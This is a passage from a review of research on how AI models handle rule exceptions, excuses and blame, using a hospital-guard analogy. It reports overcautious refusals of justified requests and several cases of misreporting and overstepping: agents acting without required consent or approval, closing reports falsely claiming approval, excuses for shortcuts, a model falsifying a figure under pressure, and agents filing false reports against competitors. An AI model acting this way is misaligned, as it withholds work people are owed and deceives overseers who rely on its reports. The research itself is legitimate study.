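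Fine-tuning also requires collecting decisions before anyone uses the model. An agent can instead keep notes as it works. *PolicyBank* (2026) tests this on tasks where the written policy differs from what the organisation requires. Agents with existing kinds of memory solved almost none of these tasks. The PolicyBank method stores structured notes about how the policy applies to each tool the agent uses. It closed as much as 82% of the gap between the agent and a human with the right answers. Staff could also read and correct such notes.

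### Requests to get round a bad rule

A model at the hospital door enforces the rule. More often, people ask a model to help them break one. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help in evading rules that do not deserve obedience, such as censorship that an authoritarian government imposes on a journalist. They call a rule "defeated" in any of four situations:

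- The authority behind it has no right to make it.
- Its content is unfair, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Someone is applying a sound rule unfairly, for instance by imposing it retroactively.
- The rule is valid and fairly applied, but the person has a compelling reason to break it.

Pattison and colleagues call the last situation a justified exception, but it is a justification in the sense used here. In the first situation, the rule arguably never bound the person.

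Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 1,290 cases, some of which involved sound rules that a model should not help anyone evade. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend a supposedly bad rule. Two people then reviewed a sample of 200 cases, and each passed 98% of them. The researchers collected answers from 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 classified each answer without being told which model had produced it.

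The models helped with 24.6% of the requests about defeated rules, compared with 4.2% for sound rules, so whether a rule was defeated made some difference. Among the defeated rules, they helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the rule was valid but the person had a compelling reason to break it (22.7%).

Some models were much more willing to help than others. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests about defeated rules, and letting the main model reason first made no real difference. Grok-4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade sound rules. On average, models were almost six times as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a sound one. Grok-4 was less than twice as likely, so its greater willingness to help is not a reliable sign of good judgment.

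### Agreeing that a rule is bad and still not helping

Pattison and colleagues also recorded whether each answer discussed the reason the rule was defeated. The classifier found that 57.5% of answers about defeated rules did, as did more than half of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues infer that models often recognise that a rule no longer deserves to be obeyed, but that this does not change what they do.

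The 57.5% figure is probably too high, because two people who checked a sample found that the classifier counted too many answers as discussing the reason. But when it reported no discussion, they agreed 96% of the time. So in roughly two-fifths of answers the model didn't discuss the reason, and "blind" is a fair description of the ones that refused. In the other three-fifths, the model may have mentioned the reason without properly weighing it.

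A model may have other grounds for refusing even when it treats the reason for breaking a rule as fully valid. Suppose a tenant asks a neighbour to help him get round the landlord's unfair rule. The neighbour might agree that the rule is unfair but decline because the plan is dangerous, because they could both get into legal trouble, or because he has heard only the tenant's side. An exception that lets the tenant break the rule wouldn't oblige the neighbour to help.

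The data partly support this reply. The classifier found that about 70% of the answers that did not help mentioned a harm separate from breaking the rule, such as physical danger or a risk to someone's privacy. It over-counted these too, so the true share is lower, but many refusals still gave a reason beyond obedience. The refusals also include answers that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route. The researchers designed the requests so that advice about complaining would not count as help. A model that told the tenant to appeal first would therefore count as refusing, although many people would give the same advice.

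Pattison and colleagues partly answer this objection. They separated out the requests that could be met without dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of how to defeat a security system, and models still failed to help with 59.6% of them. Models also distinguished better between defeated and sound rules in these safer cases. This makes it hard to attribute all the refusals to fear of misuse, but models may also have refused because they doubted the user's story. The researchers know that the rule in each case is defeated because they wrote it that way. The model has only the word of someone who wants help and can't check it, like the guard who hears that a patient has collapsed but cannot see into the room.

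The study is good evidence that models act on exceptions less often than they should. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can judge when an exception is warranted, because they were never asked whether the person would be wrong to break the rule.

### Facts that should matter and facts that shouldn't

A good judge of exceptions changes its verdict when a relevant fact changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests whether language models do this, using 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added one of three kinds of detail to each dilemma, where it made sense. They spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the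 person deciding, so that "hostages" became "your family".

Without these details, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards following the rule in a typical dilemma. Most companies' newer models leaned that way more strongly than their older ones. With the details, nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

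A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models', but for different reasons. People moved most when the victim was someone close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas without its answers shifting as theirs did. GPT-4o-mini matched people's leaning in 65% of the dilemmas, more than the other models that Sauter and Schirmer list, but its shifts for close relationships correlated only weakly with theirs. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 20 dilemmas.

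Greater sensitivity to details isn't always better. The hospital would not want its guard to open the medicine room because the visitor is his cousin, even though favouring family is natural. A detailed account of a headache should not count for more than a brief report of a heart attack. The dilemmas in this study have no agreed answers, so a shift towards breaking the rule shows that the detail had an effect, but not that it created an exception.

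Sauter and Schirmer also did not check whether an irrelevant detail would have had the same effect. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed a short personal story before each moral question. The story was pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They removed stories about serious events, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty.

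Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, and more likely to condemn other people. The effect was largest for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. When the right action was clear, such as helping a hit-and-run victim, an unpleasant story lowered the model's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Across the models, unpleasant stories reduced the probability by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. Much of the drop for Llama-3.2-3B may therefore come from putting any story before the question.

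GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, often showed no significant effect from irrelevant circumstances, so the best current models may be harder to distract than models small enough to run on a home computer. Still, telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some of them. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

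Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests how a distraction can affect a model. After a story about an untidy roommate, the reasoning covered whether the user might be in a bad mood and what someone in that mood was likely to do. The model had been asked what to choose but was working out what would probably happen, which confuses what is usual with what is required. Shaw and colleagues suggest that, in the text models learn from, stories about bad experiences often serve as excuses for bad behaviour.

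Engineers can adjust how strongly a model responds to context. Sauter and Schirmer ran Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of dilemmas with and without an added detail, and recorded the numbers inside the network each time. They subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail had changed the model's answer. This gives a direction, s, that represents the influence of the detail. They then changed the network's internal state h while it was answering a new dilemma:

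h′ = h + α·s

Finally, the researchers rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α made the model respond more strongly to the detail, and a negative α less strongly. The change lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. A hospital could use something like this to make a guard less responsive to emotional appeals. But the control can't distinguish true appeals from false ones, so the guard would respond less to the frantic father as well as to a thief with a convincing story.

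### Judging one way and acting another

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 scenarios to test whether a model's judgments match its own actions. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, and the hospital receives a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, only if the figure is below 30. One prompt asked the model which option Dana should choose. In a separate conversation, another prompt told the model that it was Dana and asked it to choose.

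OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes instead in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that qualified for this comparison, it took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Part of the difference could arise because the model was able to reason before giving a judgment but had to act by replying with a single letter. However, it contradicted itself less often in matching scenarios without the bonus or other pressure, and the reply format alone would not explain that.

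Later training seems to determine whether a model has this gap between its judgments and its actions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, but Tulu 3, which another organisation trained from the same starting weights, showed no sign of it. When OLMo-3 and the Llama model reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved closer to their judgments.

This remedy went wrong in the cases most like the father's. Reblitz-Richardson tested further scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before acting, and waiting for approval would harm someone who is not there. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying the rule. It affected the Llama model only about a seventh as much as before, and moved it towards contacting the person who could approve. So a guard that stops to think might become less likely to take a bribe but also less likely to let the father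 in. The models are small and language models wrote the scenarios, so this needs repeating with stronger systems.

Agents also fail to follow rules they have read. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange medical care for a patient and have a guide to when they need consent. They opened the guide in 76% of runs but still often acted without permission, for example by booking care the patient had not agreed to. Runs in which an agent broke a rule were longer than those in which it complied, so rushing to finish was not the main cause.

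The opposite mistake is to act on an exception that has ended or never applied. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes models controlling refunds and file deletions that correctly released one item because a manager had approved it, then released a similar item without approval. Several closing reports stated that both items had been approved. At the hospital, a guard that had rightly let the father in might then let in the next man who mentioned a child, and write in the log that a nurse had invited him.

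A guard in doubt could ask someone, but the study of the one-cent flour allowed only "yes" or "no". GPT-4o's explanation for refusing still included telling the friend about the price, which would be sensible if the friend could be reached. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models act or ask when a policy says which to do. They acted without asking in only 2 of the 600 attempts where the policy required approval. Their accuracy was 73.5% when the policy let them act, which made them look too cautious, but most of the errors came from three task templates that left out the text of the message to be sent. Without those templates, accuracy was 95.3% when they were free to act and 97.3% when they had to ask.

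The models in that test had a policy that specified when to ask, but in an unforeseen case a model has to recognise on its own that the rule may not fit. Asking also takes time, which the father, unlike the customer in the flour aisle, does not have.

### Newer models and professional exceptions

The newest models tested on exceptions do well, at least where professions have already worked out the answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. Twenty-four of the scenarios involved an exception to a professional rule. For example, doctors must normally be open with patients, but British guidance lets them withhold information if sharing it would cause the patient serious harm. Only some of the scenarios met the conditions for an exception.

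Across all the scenarios, the models recommended the appropriate action 95.9% of the time. Even if every error had been on an exception, they would have averaged about 80% on the exceptions, whereas refusals were nearly uniform in the cases of the flour and the torn shirts. In *SafePyramid* (2026), however, models often applied a written exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and missed other facts that ruled it out.

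The models were less good at giving the right reason. Depending on the model, between 25.6% and 76.9% of answers cited the professional rule that governed the case. The rest mostly relied on a more general value, such as honesty, or on ordinary moral intuition. A model can reach the right answer that way when the profession's rule agrees with common sense, but it is more likely to go wrong where the two differ, as when a lawyer's duty not to mislead the court comes before the client's interests.

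Changing the stakes also changed the models' recommendations, even though Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi designed each pair of scenarios so that the professional rule applied the same way to both. Appropriateness differed by an average of 10.3 percentage points between the low-stakes and high-stakes versions, with severe failures in a few scenarios. Naming the profession and changing the model's role from adviser to decision-maker had little effect.

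The three language models that graded the answers were also among those tested, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. More importantly, the correct answers came from published professional codes, so a model could have seen an exception in training even if the prompt didn't mention it. Guidance, textbooks and court cases have discussed a doctor's right to withhold a harmful diagnosis, but a model has to work out for itself why the case of the father at the medicine-room door is different.

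## Can formal and learned models tell an excuse from a permission?

The father at the medicine-room door has a good reason for going in, but the visitor walks in only because a trolley hides the sign and he thinks it is an ordinary room. Once he explains this, the staff let the matter drop. They don't object to the nurse on duty going in either. A guard program that only decides whether to object would therefore treat the visitor and the nurse alike, although only the nurse is allowed to come back tomorrow.

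### A second layer of rules

A defeasible logic can separate the two if it has rules for blame as well as rules for entry. In the hospital's rule base, r1 bans entry, r2 lets nurses in, and r4 requires anyone who enters despite a ban to report it. We can add two more rules:

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | Anyone who enters despite a ban is to blame | O¬enter, enter ⇒ blame |
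| b2 | This does not follow if the person could not have known of the ban | could not know ⇝ ¬blame |

The wavy arrow marks b2 as a defeater, so it can only block b1. Nothing lifts the ban for the visitor, so we can prove that he had to stay out. He went in, so he violated the norm, and r4 gives him a duty to report it. Rule b1 would also make him blameworthy, but b2 applies to him and b1 does not outrank it, so we cannot prove that he is to blame. For the nurse, r2 overrides r1, so the ban does not hold, b1 does not apply, and there is no violation to excuse.

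| Who goes in | Can we prove a ban? | Must they report it? | Can we prove blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty | No | No | No |
| Visitor who could not have seen the sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visitor who read the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If we had written the visitor's ignorance as a permission instead, anyone who could not know of the ban would be allowed to enter. The visitor would still escape blame, but he would not have to report his entry, and the hospital might never find out that a trolley was hiding its sign. A nurse who saw him heading for the door would also have no grounds for stopping him, since the rules would allow him to enter.

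The new rules still cannot distinguish an excuse from a justification. If emergency is a justification, the rescuer also violates the ban without being to blame, and we would need another defeater of b1 to represent this. One solution is to split b1 into two steps, first concluding from the violation that the act was wrong on this occasion, then concluding from its wrongness that the person is to blame. The rescuer's reason defeats the first step, and the visitor's ignorance defeats the second. Partial excuses need more than this, because a conclusion that we can either prove or not prove cannot represent degrees of blame.

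### Which kinds of ignorance excuse

Rule b2 leaves open what counts as the right kind of ignorance. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, build a logic for this on the work of the philosopher Rik Peels, who distinguishes four ways of being ignorant of something true. Here they are for a visitor and the ban on entry:

| Kind of ignorance | The visitor's state of mind | Does it excuse him? |
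|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | He believes there is no ban | Fully |
| Deep | He has never considered whether there is a ban | Fully |
| Suspending | He has wondered, but has not made up his mind | Only in part |
| Warrantless | He believes there is a ban, but does not know it | Not fully |

Peels's definition of a full excuse has the same two layers as the rules above. The person fails to meet an obligation that holds all things considered, but because of their ignorance, they are not to blame for what results. They may be ignorant of the obligation, as the visitor is, or of their ability to meet it, how to meet it, or what their act will lead to.

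In Peels's example, a man gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He has no indication that anything is wrong, so he is not to blame at all. In a second version, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the chocolate bar is open. He still doesn't know about the poison, so he is less to blame than a man who knew, but he has been reckless.

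The logic has to include the first man and exclude the second. Two earlier definitions of ignorance, "not knowing whether something is true" and "not knowing a truth", cover both men. Kubyshkina and colleagues use a narrower operator, I, and read Iφ as "the agent is excusably ignorant that φ". They define it with possible worlds, which are ways things might be. From the actual world w, the agent has access to the worlds that represent what they consider possible. Iφ is true at w when two conditions hold:

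1. φ is true at w.
2. φ is not true at any other world to which the agent has access from w.

In each of these worlds, φ can be false or have no truth value. If it is false in all of them, the agent disbelieves it. If it has no truth value in any of them, the agent has never considered it, which is deep ignorance. A man who suspects poison has access to at least one world where the chocolate is poisoned, so I does not hold for him.

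An announcement can end this kind of excuse. Kubyshkina and colleagues model the announcement by adding a world that contains it together with the truths the agent was already taking into account. Once a nurse calls out "that room is off limits", the visitor has access to a world with a ban, and he can no longer plead that he never thought of one. Logicians usually model an announcement by deleting every world where it is not true, but this fails here because the first man considers no world in which the chocolate might be poisoned. Deletion would leave him with only the actual world, so the second condition would hold trivially and he would count as ignorant of every truth.

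Kubyshkina and colleagues hold that the father is to blame for handing over the chocolate even if the announcement about the poisoner is false, as long as it contradicts nothing he already takes into account. This would be blame without the violation that b1 requires, since he has not given his daughter any poison. We could explain it by saying that he broke a different norm, against taking reckless risks with a child.

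The language has no operator for obligation, so it cannot express that a norm bound the visitor or that he violated it. Kubyshkina and colleagues assume that the ignorance already meets one of Peels's excusing conditions. The ignorance operator also describes only what someone has considered, not whether he should have considered it. A visitor who walks past a sign in plain view while staring at his phone may be just as deeply ignorant as the visitor in the trolley case. The hospital would still have to supply the words "could not have known" in b2.

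### Excuses that depend on what others might have done

Someone can also be ignorant of what other people will do. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, consider a robot, Anna, that cleans a shopping centre where a customer, Ben, may get in her way. Anna is responsible for a bad result if she could have prevented it by acting differently while Ben acted as he did. This standard is strict because Anna has to choose without knowing what Ben will do.

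Parker and colleagues therefore let her answer an accusation. The accuser names another plan that would have turned out better. Anna has a weak excuse if there is something Ben could have done that would have made her plan the better one. She has a strong excuse if her plan could have been better by at least as much as it was in fact worse. In this example, the numbers are tasks completed:

| Anna's plan | If Ben does X | If Ben does Y | If Ben does Z |
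|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Anna follows plan B and Ben does X. The accuser points out that plan A would have completed three more tasks. Anna's best reply is that B would have beaten A by two tasks if Ben had done Z. This is a weak excuse but not a strong one, so by the stronger standard she should have preferred A. By the same reasoning, she should have preferred B to C, and C to A. Whichever plan she chose, the strong standard would require her to have preferred another, so Parker and colleagues keep only the weak kind of excuse. They prove that the plans that minimise inexcusable responsibility are exactly those that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and sometimes does better.

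Weak excuses are very easy to find because the model has no probabilities. Suppose a hospital robot keeps mopping while a patient lies collapsed on the floor, and the patient comes to harm. Fetching a nurse would have been better. But if the patient had got up unaided, mopping would have been better, since he would have been fine and the floor would be clean. The robot therefore has a weak excuse, however unlikely it was that the patient would get up.

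Parker and colleagues describe an excuse as a rational justification for choosing one plan over another, which is close to a justification in the sense used here. Like the visitor's excuse, it depends on what the agent did not know at the time. But the model evaluates plans by values and contains no norms, so it cannot show that an act was permitted.

### How an agent can answer for breaking a norm

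Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, ask what an agent should be able to say when it departs from a norm that does bind it. They adapt three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a driverless car explains that it drove on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision:

- Objectively, was a collision about to happen?
- Subjectively, did the car believe that one was?
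- Practically, was it wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

Singh and Singh turn these into an argument scheme, a pattern of reasoning that holds by default. For example, a banker ought to protect a client's interest, and departing from a norm is one way to do that, so the banker should depart from it. The three standards become critical questions that can defeat the argument. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. If he does it to help her buy an expensive house, he may believe he is serving her interest while burdening her with payments she can't afford. If he does it to offset the bank's bias against minorities, they think it may meet all three standards.

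The evidence comes from court cases. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that the danger justified tying up there and that doing so was not trespass. The court therefore treated the danger as an exception.

In principle, a defensible act has to pass all three tests, so the scheme is designed for justifications. But knowing which test an act fails can help identify an excuse. Suppose a man runs into the medicine room to help a collapsed patient, who turns out to be a training dummy. He believed there was an emergency, and going in would have been right if there had been one. Because there wasn't, he has no justification, but his honest mistake may excuse him. A thief who tells the same story also fails the subjective test, though the guard may have trouble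 proving it.

The visitor behind the trolley does not fit the scheme. He didn't know the norm existed, so he isn't claiming that he should have departed from it.

### Do models blame people as people do?

Language models have no separate rules for entry and blame, but researchers can ask them about both. *MoCa* (2023) instead took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and compared models' answers with people's on what caused an event or whether an act was morally permissible. Neither question tests for excuses, because a person with an excuse may still have caused harm by doing something impermissible. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they weighted the factors in the stories quite differently from people. A model could therefore reach the same verdict as people without responding to the facts that led people to it.

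Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ask about responsibility and blame separately. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows. The questions are how responsible each of them is and how much each should be blamed, and the possible answers are "high", "medium", "low" and "no".

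The story contains two possible excuses, since the general didn't know and the soldier was under orders. Other stories come from Reddit posts in which people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Two social psychologists answered 8,800 questions independently, in Chinese and English, and agreed on 86.8% of them. Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 questions on which the two agreed and put them to 32 models. This table shows how often the answers matched the psychologists':

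| Method | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 56.9% (GPT-5-mini) | 60.0% (Grok-4.3) |
| Average of 32 language models | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 40.9% | About 31% |
| A fixed rule that uses labels for five factors | 33.5% | 46.9% |

The average model was barely better on responsibility than always giving the same answer. On blame, a short hand-written rule did better than the average model, but the rule was given labels stating whether each person had acted knowingly, freely and so on, while the models had to work these facts out from the story. The models were better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility, so some of their errors on blame came from choosing the wrong level for people they had ranked correctly.

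Larger open models agreed with the psychologists more often than smaller ones. The commercial models were mostly small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the strongest current systems may do better. Asking the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%. Telling them to go through the five factors first raised it only to 41.9%.

The results for people who acted in ignorance are the most relevant to the visitor's case. GPT-5-mini's blame verdicts matched the psychologists' 59.9% of the time when the person knew or should have foreseen the harm, but only 35.5% of the time when the person could not have foreseen it. Grok-4.3 showed almost no difference, at 60.9% and 59.1%. Yu and colleagues caution that the two groups of questions also differ in other ways, and the figures don't show whether GPT-5-mini was too harsh or too lenient.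 Still, a hospital choosing a guard would want to check this difference as well as the overall score.

### Looking for excuses inside a model

A model that gives the wrong level of blame might still have registered that the person didn't know. Yu and colleagues looked for such information in five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, or weights. As a model answers, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these states after the model had written out its reasoning, at the point where it was about to give its verdict. For each factor, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state z whether the factor is present:

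p(present) = σ(w · z + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the number b, and σ turns the total into a probability. A probe could succeed by using incidental patterns, such as lifeguards usually appearing in stories about drowning. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues divided their constructed stories into eight types, such as traffic accidents and food allergies, and tested each probe on a type left out of its training. They split the Reddit stories at random, and the published scores combine both sets, so the scores only partly measure performance on unfamiliar types of story.

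To test whether this information could affect the verdict, they changed the hidden state during the model's answer, much as Sauter and Schirmer did with their dilemmas:

h′ = h ± αv

Here v is the direction that the probe associates with the factor, after removing most of what it shares with the other factors. α sets the size of the change. Adding "foreknowledge", for example, should raise responsibility and blame, and subtracting it should lower them. The table gives the results for each factor. Chance accuracy for the probe is 50%, and depth is how far through the model's layers the change was made.

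| Factor | Question it answers | How well probes detected it | Did changing it move verdicts as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person do the act deliberately? | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Yes, in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
| Obligation | Did they have a duty to prevent the harm? | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Yes, in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
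| Foreknowledge | Did they know, or should they have foreseen it? | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | For both verdicts in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Voluntariness | Did they act freely, without orders or pressure? | Varied by model | Yes, in all five models, but only at some middle layers |
| Controllability | Could they in practice have prevented it? | Varied by model | Rarely |

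The main results show which tests passed, not the average size of the effect, but the standard for passing was demanding. The change had to move the verdict by at least one level in the predicted direction on significantly more than half of the questions, both on its own and compared with a random change of the same size and a change based on a probe trained on shuffled labels. At 60% depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, factor and verdict passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer.

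In the Qwen models, foreknowledge reliably affected responsibility but not blame. This is odd, because ignorance is a standard excuse and should affect blame at least as much as responsibility. Foreknowledge could still have had a real effect on blame that was too small to show up reliably.

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover a factor from a model's hidden state. It doesn't show that the model uses that information or has a concept of the factor. In many of the constructed stories, a person's role settles whether they had an obligation, so a probe for obligation might be detecting who is in charge. It might also pick up a conclusion the model has just written in its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested a classifier that used only short strings of letters from the story. The probes beat it across most layers in the three larger models, so in those models they were detecting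 more than the wording.

The interventions are better evidence because they show that moving along a direction can change the verdict. But good judgment requires more than this. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, yet its responsibility verdicts matched the psychologists' only about 14% of the time, worse than picking one of the four answers at random.

None of the five factors records whether a norm permitted the act. "Obligation" here means a duty to prevent the harm, so it doesn't distinguish the nurse, who may enter, from the visitor, who may not. A more direct test would describe both and ask whether each was allowed in, whether each is to blame, and whether each owes a report. A model that gets only the blame question right could have confused the excuse with a permission.

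### The same events, told differently

People usually give excuses as part of a story, and how they tell it can change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had a separate model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict.

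Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the 4% to 13% of verdicts that changed when the models were given the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. One version kept the first person but removed the forum's style and slang, and another told the story in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts, covering all kinds of edits, and agreed that every one preserved the conflict, so changes to the facts probably don't explain much of the difference.

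Some of these changes matter less than others, since a verdict that moves from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" counts as changed even though neither verdict blames the narrator. But cases in which the model blamed no one were the most likely to change, and we would expect these to include many people with a good excuse or a permission. In the hospital example, a model might clear the visitor when he says "I walked in and had no idea there was a ban", but blame him when a nurse writes "A visitor entered the restricted room without noticing the sign".

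Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added sentences that contained an opinion but no new excuse. Saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted tended to increase the blame, and so, often, did the narrator's insistence on having done nothing wrong. That a bare denial usually failed is reassuring, but a guard should not become harsher because someone denies wrongdoing, since the nurse would truthfully say the same thing.

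The wording of the task had an even larger effect. The set-ups differed in whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and in whether the instructions came in a separate system message. Any two of these structured set-ups produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A hospital that tested its guard with one form of question could therefore get quite different verdicts after a small change to the software.

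### Bad excuses

A model that responds to excuses can also accept false ones. A thief can say "I didn't see the sign" as easily as the visitor can, but the guard could check whether a trolley was blocking it. If the sign was in plain view, the claim may still be true, but it is a much weaker excuse.

Agents can also offer excuses for their own violations. An October 2026 study examines the justifications models give for taking shortcuts. An agent's records can sometimes show whether these justifications are true. In the medical-booking tests described earlier, for example, the records showed whether an agent had opened the guide to consent. An agent that opened it and then booked care without the patient's consent could not plausibly claim it had never considered whether it needed permission.

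Training could make this problem worse. If a designer penalises an agent only for violations it knew about, the agent may get more reward by not opening the guide. Setting off a fire alarm to get into the medicine room is similar, but it creates an exception rather than an excuse. Under the operator I, the agent's ignorance would be excusable, because it would never have considered the rule. Rule b2 would not excuse it, since an agent with the guide at hand could have known.

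## Can an agent predict when a violation will go unsanctioned or a rule has lapsed?

An agent that has not read the hospital's guide can still learn from how people react to one another, but often no one reacts. Suppose someone walks into the medicine room and no one sanctions them. They may have had permission or an excuse, or they may have entered in secret. Staff may tolerate the violation, or the rule may have lapsed. It is also possible that staff usually enforce the rule and the person was lucky.

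### What silence can rule out

The table applies Bayes' rule to these explanations, using made-up numbers. We multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing no sanction under that explanation, then divide each product by their sum, 0.89, so that the results add up to 1. The last column also takes into account that a nurse was watching.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of no sanction | After no sanction | After no sanction, with a witness |
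|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted entry | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Excused violation | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Unseen violation | 0.20 | 1 | 0.22 | – |
| Tolerated violation | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Lapsed rule | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Violation of a rule that staff enforce | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Silence nearly rules out the last explanation, lowering its probability from 0.10 to about 0.01. It barely changes how likely the other explanations are relative to each other. Permission is still ten times as likely as a lapse, as it was before anyone went in.

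Knowing that there was a witness rules out an unseen violation. The chance that the person broke a binding rule then falls from 38% to 20%, and most of that 20% is tolerated violations. This assumes that unseen violators are like the thief, who waits until the corridor is empty and would not have gone in with a nurse there.

Watching the same person for longer doesn't help the agent tell permission from a lapsed rule. If she goes in ten times in front of witnesses and nobody objects, the probability of permission rises to about 0.85 and the probability of toleration falls to 0.06. But permission is still exactly ten times as likely as a lapse, because nobody would object in either case. To tell them apart, the agent has to watch other people. If the rule has lapsed, visitors and porters will also go in unchallenged, but if she is a nurse with a standing exception, staff will still stop a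 visitor.

A sanction is more informative. With the same numbers, a telling-off raises the probability of an enforced violation from 0.10 to 0.82. But this example assumes that nobody is told off for a permitted entry, which is too optimistic. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that could report each other for breaking norms. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In two of the three settings, a system that removed every reported agent removed compliant agents almost as fast as noncompliant ones.

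A witness's silence may also have little to do with approval. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which studies language models in a game where they can pay to punish each other, points out that each player may prefer to leave punishment to the others because it costs the punisher. A nurse at the end of a long shift may see the porter go in, disapprove, and hope a colleague will deal with him.

### Agents that predict disapproval

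In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn to predict what their group will punish. In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster as its share of the total increases. Everyone does better if the group settles on a single colour, but half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see what it has been doing.

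Agents can punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. If the agent is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, the system records a "sanctioning opportunity". It logs disapproval if the agent fires and approval if it doesn't, and every agent can learn from the whole log.

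Each agent trains a classifier, Ψ, on this log. The input c is a picture of what the potential punisher saw, and Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of disapproval. Training reduces the following loss, where z is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval, and M is the number of opportunities:

loss = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

The loss is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to what happened. An agent also gets a bonus for punishing when Ψ is at least 0.5 and a penalty for punishing when Ψ is lower. In most of the experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

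The classifiers soon became accurate at telling approval from disapproval. Over 20 runs, groups that used them earned more in total than groups that didn't, even after subtracting losses from punishment, and their leading colour came to cover more than half the berry sites on average. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because of chance events in early planting and punishing.

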